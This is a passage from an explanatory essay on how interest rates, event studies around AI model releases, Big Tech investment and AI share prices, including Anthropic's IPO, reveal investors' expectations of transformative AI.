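The papers differ mainly in who gains from AI. In the 2025 model, all households are alike and each can prepare for AI by buying capital, whereas in the 2026 model AI moves wealth towards households that already hold risky assets such as shares. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who determine the price of safe bonds may not be among those who gain. If AI makes their work less valuable, they can expect to consume less in future even while the economy grows fast.

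In the formula, g is the consumption growth of the people who buy the bonds, which need not match national growth. If they expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 1% − 1% = 0%, however fast the economy is growing. Fear of losing their jobs would make them save even more and could push the rate below zero. Barr expects households to save less, but this depends on them expecting higher wages, and they would save more if they expected lower ones.

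Chow and colleagues had answered a version of this objection in 2023. They argued that rich investors have more influence on prices, and they doubted that 30% growth was possible "without having economy-wide benefits". But several of the growth models described earlier combine very fast growth with falling wages. Higher taxes on the winners could still spread the gains, though whether bondholders expect that depends on politics as much as economics.

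Their later paper gives some support to both sides. It discusses models in which people cannot borrow freely and the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save, not on whoever is richest. In the simplest of these models, that person's worries about her income lower the rate by a fixed amount, and faster growth raises it as much as it would without those worries. This result requires the risk to her income to be unrelated to national output. AI that raised output by replacing workers would violate that condition, since the risk of losing a job would grow along with the economy.

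Maresca's 2026 result seems to require many people to keep buying safe bonds while shares offer a return more than 20 percentage points higher, which is its main difficulty. Some would surely switch to shares. But many households own few shares even now, and people who fear for their jobs have good reason to avoid risky investments. Professional investors can switch more easily, and they hold much of the government debt, so the result is more convincing as an explanation of modestly lower rates than as a reason to ignore rates altogether.

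Interest rates can fall even if bondholders do not lose from AI. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go to wealthy households, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. For example, someone whose wealth jumps from $10 million to $100 million might spend only a little more and invest the rest. The extra savings lower interest rates, which helps companies finance more AI. Consumption can rise for nearly everyone in this model, so low rates would be compatible with a widely shared boom.

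### When money buys better things

This argument assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they grow richer. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also changes what a dollar can buy. Televisions, for example, have become much better as well as cheaper. If AI improves goods enough, or creates new ones that people badly want, a dollar could be worth more in the future than it is now, even to someone much richer. People would then save for those goods, and interest rates would fall.

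For example, suppose investors expect that in 2045 a medical treatment will add twenty healthy years to a person's life and cost $500,000. Someone who expects her income to triple by then might still save as much as possible now to be sure she can afford it. If new goods like this exactly offset the effect of higher expected income on saving, the growth term would drop out of the formula, and with ρ at 1% the real rate would be 1% at any rate of growth.

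Chow and colleagues now accept this as an exception. In their 2023 paper, they cite work by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep the value of an extra dollar high forever. They also discuss people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If everyone in the country became ten times richer, such people would feel no richer and would have no reason to save less. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper lists both cases among its exceptions, along with households that do not look ahead at all.

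*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum critique of the original argument, raised the problem of new goods, but a later note on the critique offers the guess that an extra dollar would still lose value in an AI boom and that most investors who expected a boom would think so too. On that view, nobody can infer investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect it soon. The cross-country data support this, because growth over the past thirty years also brought new and better goods, and real rates still tended to rise when forecasters expected more growth. AI could change what people buy much more than past growth did, but anyone who wants to ignore interest rates for this reason would have to show that it will.

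New medicines, rising inequality and the desire to keep up with the neighbours can all weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but they don't explain why rates would stay low if investors expected extinction, because a bond is worthless if nobody will be alive to receive the payment. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a widespread fear of extinction than against hopes of a boom, provided that investors have thought about extinction at all. A small probability of extinction would still be hard to detect in bond yields. A 10% chance within thirty years would add about a third of a percentage point to the thirty-year yield, the same as a 10% chance of a boom.

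## How bond yields have moved as AI has advanced

The ten-year real yield on US government bonds fell to a low of −1.21% in November 2021 (Commodities Chart, *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates*, 2026), so lenders were accepting a loss after inflation. By 2 December 2026 it had reached 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.97% in early April. The thirty-year real yield rose from a low of −0.59% in December 2021 (Commodities Chart, *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates*, 2026) to almost 3% at the August 2026 auction. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields between February and late September 2026 came from higher real yields rather than higher expected inflation.

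These yields are high only by the standards of the past two decades. In January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, the ten-year and thirty-year real yields were both about 4.4%. A real yield of 3% can therefore occur without unusual expectations about AI.

The method behind the bond table in the previous section gives a rough limit on how much hope of a boom the recent rise could contain. The thirty-year real yield was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues first wrote about it in 2023. Suppose investors then saw no chance of a boom, and that a growing belief in one caused the whole rise to 3%. Because a boom would make the bond nearly worthless, the chance they now see is about equal to the fall in its price:

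1 − e^(−30 × 0.014) = 0.34

That is about one in three. If AI caused only a fifth of the rise, the chance would be about 8%.

Halperin also thinks other causes matter. He told Roytburg in September 2026 that real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, which had reached about 2% of GDP a year. Rates were still far below what explosive growth would imply. He forecast that the next five years would be "like the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", so even he expects a bigger boom than real yields suggest, since they are below their dot-com peak.

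Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They thought inflation and government deficits mattered more, and that AI affected yields mainly through expected growth rather than borrowing. Other analysts emphasise borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the highest real yields in over a decade across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Investors have limited money for long-term bonds, so when technology companies sell more of them, the Treasury may have to offer a higher yield too.

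This competition may be weakening. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that many large technology companies now pay a more typical corporate premium over Treasury yields than they did in autumn 2025. This makes investors who want a very safe asset less likely to treat these companies' bonds as substitutes for Treasuries. In any case, heavy borrowing shows that companies expect to profit from AI, which is a much weaker belief than expecting AI to multiply everyone's income.

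### Why estimates of r* rose by only about one point

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, measure r* as the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years from now. A ten-year yield depends on r*, but also on the short-term rates investors expect over the next five years and on a term premium, the extra return they want for the risk of holding a long bond.

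Suppose investors at first expect a short-term real rate of −2% for five years and 0% for the next five, and want no term premium. The ten-year real yield is then the average, −1%. Later they expect 2% for five years and 1% for the next five, which averages 1.5%, and they want a term premium of one percentage point, so the yield is 2.5%. The yield has risen by 3.5 points, but r* has risen by only one point, from 0% to 1%.

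In 2021, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero while prices rose fast, so short-term real rates were deeply negative. It later raised its rate to fight inflation, which increased yields without changing what investors expected in the long run.

Christensen and Rudebusch used four statistical models of bond prices to remove term premiums and, in two of the models, the extra yield TIPS pay because they are harder to trade. Depending on the model, r* rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Surveys of professional forecasters also imply a rise of about one point. These estimates end before the large rise in yields in 2026, and they would not capture a boom that investors expected to start more than ten years later.

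### Yields around thirty model releases

Yields respond to so many things that we can infer little about AI from their level. An event study partly avoids this problem by testing whether prices move unusually around the dates of a given kind of news. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Yields fell around these releases, on average by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

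Andrews and Farboodi used windows of 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release. Long windows allow for information leaking before the release. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-4.5 a week early, and yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. But even the shorter windows add up to 930 days, in a period with only about 800 trading days, so some of them overlap. The overlap is worst in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 release dates. To deal with it, they estimate an average effect for each day relative to a release, such as three days before it, and add the effects together when a day belongs to several windows. This method could give misleading results if releases differ a lot in their effects.

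Two tests measure how easily chance could produce such falls. The permutation test replaces the release dates with random dates from the same year, repeats the calculation 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates give an equally extreme result. It assumes that release timing within a year is effectively random. The time-shift test keeps the release dates but shifts the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for laboratories that rush out a model because a rival has just released one. The test needs a long stretch of data after each release, so it covers only 22 of the 30 dates.

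Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad. They used Metaculus forecasts of when someone would announce the first general AI system, defined as one that can pass a demanding Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05. The p-values are corrected for testing twelve yields, since one might fall sharply by chance.

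| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and a further correction for having tried two windows would double it to 0.078. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. After the same correction, their lowest p-value is 0.014 in the permutation test and 0.06 in the time-shift test.

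In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the AGI forecast moved earlier by a larger amount. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. The corrected p-value across all the yields was 0.003. In the longer window, the correlation was much weaker and the p-value was 0.441. This may be because another month of unrelated news hides the effect, or because the effect was never very reliable.

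The falls in yields around good-news releases do not depend on any single release. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which by itself would have pushed yields down, but the results are similar without that date. The direction is also the same when any two or three dates are left out, although some combinations make the falls statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the falls remain when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news.

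The size of the falls is harder to believe if one takes the standard theory literally. With γ, the dislike of uneven consumption, set at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or else lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. The first would cut expected growth from 2% to about 0.5% during an investment boom. The second would mean that investors in late 2022 put the yearly chance of such an outcome at 2.93% or more. That chance alone would have added almost three points to real rates, but the thirty-year real yield was then about 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also call the magnitudes surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible.

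Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation since the first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). In that version, they examined model releases in 2023 and 2024 from five laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. They concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both, and that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism". By July 2026 they had found that yields fell mainly after good news about AI, and other economists had proposed reasons why good news might lower yields. They now say only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that they cannot tell from the data which belief changed. Even this goes a little beyond the evidence, because yields could also move by a tenth of a point if investors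 expected AI to have ordinary effects on inflation or on the Federal Reserve.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all of these releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computer. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models and studied 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

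Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models but rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The pooled effect across all releases was close to zero. That result would remove the original study's awkward implication that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points.

The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. Its p-values range from 0.04 to 0.08, and in a simpler comparison of median changes it is mostly within the range that random dates produce. The movements are also smaller for thirty-year TIPS, which fall 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rise 7 to 9 around open ones. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either movement alone. But Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which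 both mainly released open models.

If the difference between open and closed models is real, investors were responding to more than how capable AI had become. Open and closed models use similar technology, and AGI forecasts moved similarly around both. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead many more companies to invest in their own AI systems, which would increase borrowing and raise yields. Investors might also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. That would fit Maresca's theory that yields fall when bondholders miss out on the gains from AI.

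The two studies differ on whether yields moved differently after good and bad news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and those that moved it later. For closed models alone, good news did seem to come with larger falls in yields, as in the other study, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. With so few releases, dividing them further leaves smaller groups and makes it easier to find a pattern that will not last.

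### Narrower windows and the rise in r*

Christensen and Rudebusch avoided most of the overlap by using three-day windows around 26 release dates. These windows cover 75 of the roughly 1,400 trading days from January 2020 to September 2025. In total, r* fell by 23 to 35 basis points in the windows, depending on the model, but rose by about 116 over the whole period, so the rise must have happened on other days.

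The ten-year real yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day inside the AI windows, or about 97 basis points in total. Since r* fell by only about 28 basis points on average, most of the fall in yields came from changes in term premiums or in the rates investors expected over the next few years. Most of these results are marginally significant, but they are in the same direction as those from the longer windows, which used a different method, so coincidence is less likely.

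Short windows leave less time for unrelated news, but they work only if investors understand a new model quickly. Nvidia's record one-day loss in January 2025 came a full week after DeepSeek released the model that commentators blamed for it. A three-day window around the release would have missed that reaction. Short windows also require exact release dates. Christensen and Rudebusch changed the release date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024 after checking Google's records.

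They applied the same method to 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates for new laws and unexpected political deals. The windows around this news account for 17 to 34 basis points of the rise in r*, or about a fifth. r* fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest that global causes, such as growing barriers to trade and investment, may have contributed.

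Their result doesn't rule out the claims by Halperin and ING that AI has helped raise real rates. Investors also learn about AI from company earnings, spending plans and bond sales, which mostly come on different dates from model releases. Investment in AI could therefore raise yields over the years even if yields fall for a few days around each new model.

### Why yields might fall on good news

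Halperin told Roytburg that falling yields "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". Investors may have expected more from each model. But if so, yields should have fallen most around the releases that pushed AGI forecasts later, and those releases had no clear effect on yields. The explanation could still work if bond investors judged the models more harshly than Metaculus forecasters did, or if investors believe that faster AI progress will slow consumption growth.

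Repeated disappointment is also hard to reconcile with efficient markets. Investors disappointed by a dozen models should start to expect less, and traders who notice the pattern could profit by buying bonds two weeks before each release. Their purchases would make yields fall earlier and remove the pattern. Any explanation in which yields keep moving the same way on a predictable kind of news has this problem, which is a good reason to suspect that chance contributed.

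Yields would also fall if investors thought extinction had become less likely, but that would require them to find rapid progress reassuring. Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless if humanity went extinct. If the perceived chance of extinction fell from 10% to 8%, both prices would rise by about 2% and their ratio would stay the same. Around releases, however, long-term ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS, so a change in perceived extinction risk can't be the only cause. Neither can a change in the perceived chance of limitless abundance.

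Two models from the previous section predict that yields fall on good news. In Maresca's 2026 model, many bondholders lose from AI, and in Caballero's savings glut, wealthy households save much of what they gain. Both mechanisms depend on owners of risky assets becoming richer. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around releases. This is evidence against both mechanisms, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period and any gains to their owners would not appear in those prices.

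AI news could also lower yields by changing what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do. Kevin Warsh, its current chair, has argued that AI will increase what the economy can produce and so hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower. If investors agree, good news about AI should reduce the real rates they expect over the next few years. TIPS yields did fall most at short maturities around good-news releases, as this explanation implies. But short-term inflation expectations rose slightly around those releases, though by too little to distinguish from chance, so the data don't support the part of the argument about inflation.

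None of these explanations shows why yields don't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases and 0.5 points around the supposedly bad ones. This evidence is plausible but thin, since the probability was already above 95% by late 2023 and could hardly rise further.

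### Whether growth makes government debt safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, give the most detailed account of why good news about growth might lower Treasury yields. The government ultimately repays its debt from primary surpluses, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest. Faster growth automatically raises tax revenue but has little effect on spending for programmes such as Medicare, which depends largely on how many people turn 65. Bondholders therefore gain when productivity grows faster, because the government can more easily repay them without resorting to inflation.

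They start from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) published rules of thumb. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than expected for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The total deficit widens by $388 billion, which is less than the $529 billion gap between those two figures, possibly because slower growth also lowers the interest rates the government pays.

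Kung, Lustig and Paron then apply these sensitivities to the CBO's thirty-year budget projections. In today's money, they value the surpluses of the next thirty years at −$12.5 trillion, because the CBO expects deficits, and everything after that at $44.6 trillion. Together these equal the debt's market value:

−12.5 + 44.6 = $32.1 trillion

They chose the second number to make the total match. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points higher, the first number improves to −$11.2 trillion. The second hardly changes, because the effects of a larger economy and higher interest rates almost cancel out. The debt is then worth $33.4 trillion, a gain of $1.3 trillion or about 4%. Without the rise in interest rates, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

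Their post gives two estimates of how far this would lower yields, 70 basis points in the main text and 101 in the notes. A rough check favours the lower one. When yields fall by one percentage point, a bond's price rises by about 1% for each year until the average payment. A 4% price gain therefore implies that yields fall by 70 basis points if payments are on average almost six years away, or by 101 if they are four years away. The average maturity of US government debt is about six years. The post is also inconsistent about how much revenue rises for each 1% of extra GDP. It first gives 1.07%, but later says the argument depends on a figure of 1.53%.

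Even so, this explanation requires much smaller changes in belief than the standard theory. Across the 17 releases that Kung, Lustig and Paron consider, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days. If a 0.1-point rise in expected growth lowers the yield by 70 basis points, the average release raised expected growth by only about 0.013 points. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 points that most groups in Halperin's survey expected from AI.

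The evidence that Treasury yields fell because government debt became safer is mixed. If it had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around good-news releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a government that borrows in its own currency is more likely to let inflation reduce its debts than to default. Corporate bonds are a stronger test. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good-news releases, but corporate yields fell too and the gap did not widen. AI news could have made companies look safer at the same time, which would hide the effect.

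Yields on TIPS, which already protect investors against inflation, fell too. A lower term premium could explain that fall, but not the fall in r*, because Christensen and Rudebusch estimate r* after removing the term premium. So a lower term premium may account for part of the fall in yields, but other causes must have contributed.

Congress could also give away the extra revenue. It cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a couple of years. Kung, Lustig and Paron acknowledge that bondholders who bet on AI are also betting that Congress will not give away the revenue again.

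Safer government debt can lower yields only by a limited amount, because safety mainly reduces the extra return that investors demand for inflation and other risks. A confident expectation of 10% growth would add about eight percentage points to real rates, by Halperin's rule of thumb. Safer debt could help explain why yields dip by a tenth of a percentage point when a new AI model comes out, but it could not keep real yields near 3% if investors were sure of such growth.

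## What share prices and company investment imply

Shareholders can gain from an AI boom in a way that bondholders cannot, because dividends can grow with profits while a bond's payments stay the same. High prices for AI shares may therefore be evidence that investors expect a boom, but share prices also depend on the return that investors demand, how much profit competition leaves, and whether the public can buy shares in the companies that gain.

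### Why faster growth can leave share prices unchanged

If a company's dividends grow at the same rate every year forever, the formula for a share price given earlier simplifies to

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate of dividends. A share that will pay $2 next year, with r at 8% and g at 3%, is worth $2/0.05, or $40.

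Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 3% to 6%. If the return investors demand (r) stayed at 8%, the share price would jump from $40 to $100. But people who expect to be richer are less willing to save, so r should rise too. If r also rises by three points, to 11%, the share is still worth $40. If people dislike uneven consumption more strongly (γ = 2), r rises by six points and the price falls to $25 despite the higher growth. In the model that Wachter and Wachter use to study interest rates, r rises exactly as fast as expected growth, so a claim on all the country's future consumption is worth 49.5 times a year's consumption whether or not investors expect AI booms.

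Comparing AI shares with other shares removes part of this problem, because a higher interest rate affects both. If AI shares rise by more, investors probably expect profits to shift towards AI companies, which can happen without much growth in total output. Total output could also grow a lot while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. And some of the profits may go to companies that are still private, such as OpenAI, or that don't exist yet.

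### What five companies' spending implies

Managers also reveal what they expect by building data centres, and they lose a great deal of money if they are wrong. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at $755 billion, or about 2.4% of US GDP, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. They estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, though none of the five had published a forecast for that year.

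Wachter and Wachter's total for 2026 included $690 billion for the four largest spenders. By October, these four had raised their plans to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). All five companies together had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, and construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

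Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive the AI industry must have become for this spending to pay off. They assume that in 2022 the companies only replaced what wore out. Servers and chips last about four years, so a quarter of them wear out each year, and spending of $155 billion implies equipment worth $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion. If AI then becomes M times as productive, the companies should own M times as much equipment, because at that point the last dollar they spend earns the same return as before. To get there between 2024 and 2027, they must replace a quarter of the old equipment, buy the extra M − 1, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

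total spending / $620 billion = 0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M

Actual and forecast spending for the four years totals $2,452 billion, which makes M about 2.7. More than half of this spending only replaces worn-out equipment. M does not depend much on the uncertain figures. It would be 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, and it stays at 2.7 under the higher plans from October.

The AI industry produced about 3% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5% to GDP once the companies have installed the equipment. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

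| Further booms | Assumed chance | AI productivity (1 = before the boom) | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 | 5% |
| One | 50% | 7.2 | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5 | 58% |

Only the first row comes from the investment figures. It implies about three quarters of a percentage point of extra growth a year over seven years, which is far more than Acemoglu expects but would still leave growth below 3%. The other rows depend on a 50% chance of a new boom in each of the two years. Wachter and Wachter did not measure that probability, but chose it to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Two further booms, the scenario they call "singularity", would add about 7% a year, which is well short of explosive growth.

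The calculation also assumes that the companies are investing rationally on the whole. If managers are too optimistic because of a bubble, M measures their optimism rather than what AI can do. Competition may also lead them to overinvest. If five companies each build enough to serve most of the market, each may be acting sensibly given its own expectations, but those expectations cannot all be right. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get values of M from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So every company seems to expect a large improvement, but adding their plans together may overstate what any one of them thinks the industry can earn. Cautious managers could also invest too little, which would make the estimate too low.

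Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of an AI boom after 2030. In May 2026, the S&P 500 paid a dividend of 1.06% of its price. They add an equity premium of 5% to the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and round the sum to a required return of 8%. The dividend yield equals the required return minus dividend growth, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. In their model, each boom makes the AI industry 169% more productive, so a yearly chance of about 4% gives average growth of 7%.

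This estimate is much weaker than the one from investment. To infer growth from prices, Wachter and Wachter have to assume a required return, which depends on an equity premium that nobody can observe. If investors want a premium of 3% instead of 5%, the price implies growth of 4.6% and a 2.7% yearly chance of a boom. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI. If two percentage points of that 4.6% come from ordinary growth, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks, through which companies now return a lot of money to shareholders. The 4% is best read as an illustration of how small a yearly chance of a boom can support a very high share price.

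### AI shares as insurance

Investors could pay a lot for AI shares because they fear losing income to AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, imagines a household that might lose much of its income in a sudden AI boom. AI shares would rise sharply in that boom, so they work like insurance, and people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

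In the main example, the boom raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before and values an extra dollar about three times as much. The boom also raises each dollar of dividends from AI shares to $3.20 and each dollar from other shares to $1.20. With a 1% chance of such a boom each year, investors pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. A chance of extinction narrows this gap, because nobody would be alive to receive the dividends.

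The premium exists because households cannot buy the private companies and founders' stakes that would gain most. If they could, they would be able to insure themselves fully, and most of the premium would disappear. Recent stock market listings have only begun to change this. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it offered about 5% of the company.

Chen's example shows that prices for AI shares can be high without investors thinking a boom is likely, but it is less convincing as an explanation of actual prices. People who live on wages most need this insurance, and many of them own few shares. Wealthy investors hold most of the market, and an AI boom would probably make them richer. AI shares would then pay off when these investors least need the money, so they would pay less for them. Shares work this way in Wachter and Wachter's model, where AI raises the equity premium.

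Chen discloses in the preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper. He gave them a page and a half of instructions and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. He also admits that one proposition is wrong as written because of a mistake in his instructions, which the agents that checked the paper missed. That proposition concerns whether households would want to block AI development, not the price of AI shares. The insurance argument builds on earlier work by human economists about innovations that displace existing workers and firms.

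### A fictional memo about 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 1.66%, according to Lichtenberg's *The week the AI scare turned real* (2026). Software companies' shares fell especially sharply, and IBM's fell 13%.

In the scenario, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents. They spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Laid-off workers spend less, and some can no longer pay their mortgages. AI also puts middlemen out of business. Competitors use AI to build rival delivery apps in weeks, for example, and DoorDash's profits disappear. Customers who can build their own software stop paying for subscriptions, so software companies default on their loans. Output keeps rising, but the gains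 go to the owners of computing power, who do not spend them. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP". By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply that week, which Lichtenberg describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Citadel noted that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It also argued that mass automation would need far more computing power, raising the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. Its main argument was that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, and that owners who earn more will spend or invest the money. Citadel claimed that the scenario could happen only if labour income collapsed completely and owners spent none of their gains.

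That last claim goes too far. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers who would have spent $90 of it to shareholders who would spend only $50 of it. Spending falls by $40 unless companies invest more or the central bank cuts interest rates enough to make up the difference. Both would probably happen to some extent, but demand can fall without the extreme conditions that Citadel describes.

The economist Paul Krugman replied more carefully in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that AI might quickly destroy some industries, as streaming did to video rental, but could think of no case in which this had caused a recession. Customers who pay lower prices have more to spend elsewhere. A recession could follow if the losers had borrowed heavily and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but Krugman saw no evidence of that. Citrini's scenario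 depends on this happening through mortgages and loans to software companies, so the main disagreement is about how much debt depends on income that AI could take away.

The memo contained no new facts, so it should not have moved prices if they already reflected all public information. Krugman thought it might have contributed to the fall, but he also pointed to other news. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had announced new ones, and the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. Investors also feared an American attack on Iran, which came by the end of the week. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, blamed the fall partly on too many investors holding the same positions, and compared the fall to a bank run that starts with a false rumour.

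Even if the memo caused the whole 1.66% fall in share prices, investors did not come to believe it. Prices would fall that much if investors thought a 38% crash had become four or five percentage points more likely. Share prices have since reached a record, and unemployment has stayed low. The scenario could still come true by 2028, but so far the economy has not moved towards it.

One part of the memo has held up better. The Thursday after it appeared, the payments company Block announced that it would cut about 40% of its staff because of AI, and its shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Some analysts compared the situation to the "Engels' pause" in industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers' share of US business output fell to a record low by the autumn, which is consistent with that comparison. Share prices can therefore rise because AI replaces workers,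 even if the economy grows no faster.

### What Anthropic's share price requires

Until late 2026, investors could mostly bet on AI through companies that also sold something else, such as advertising, cloud storage or chips for video games. Anthropic's listing let them bet on AI more directly. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The $83 price was above the range of $70 to $78 given a day earlier in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees and others may receive later (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Whether those shares are counted probably explains why the Associated Press valued the company at $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, while FutureSearch (2026) valued it at $1.28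 trillion.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $16.9 billion. At that rate, the company was valued at about 22 times its yearly revenue. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that the company lost over $8 billion in the first half of the year, excluding a large accounting charge, but reported an operating profit in the latest quarter.

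The profits needed to justify the price depend on what return buyers want and on what other investors will pay later. Suppose Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares for ten years. If buyers want 10% a year, the company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1^10, or $3.9 trillion, in 2036. If investors then pay 20 times its yearly profit, which is normal for a large, growing company, it must earn $195 billion a year. The table varies these assumptions.

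| Return buyers want | Profit needed in 2036 if shares sell for 20 times profit | If they sell for 30 times profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | $162 billion | $108 billion |
| 10% a year | $195 billion | $130 billion |
| 15% a year | $303 billion | $202 billion |

Other companies have earned profits this large without transforming the world economy. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, listed at $1.71 trillion in 2019 after making $111 billion in a year, according to figures compiled by R&D World. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $260 billion, which is more than all but one of the figures in the table.

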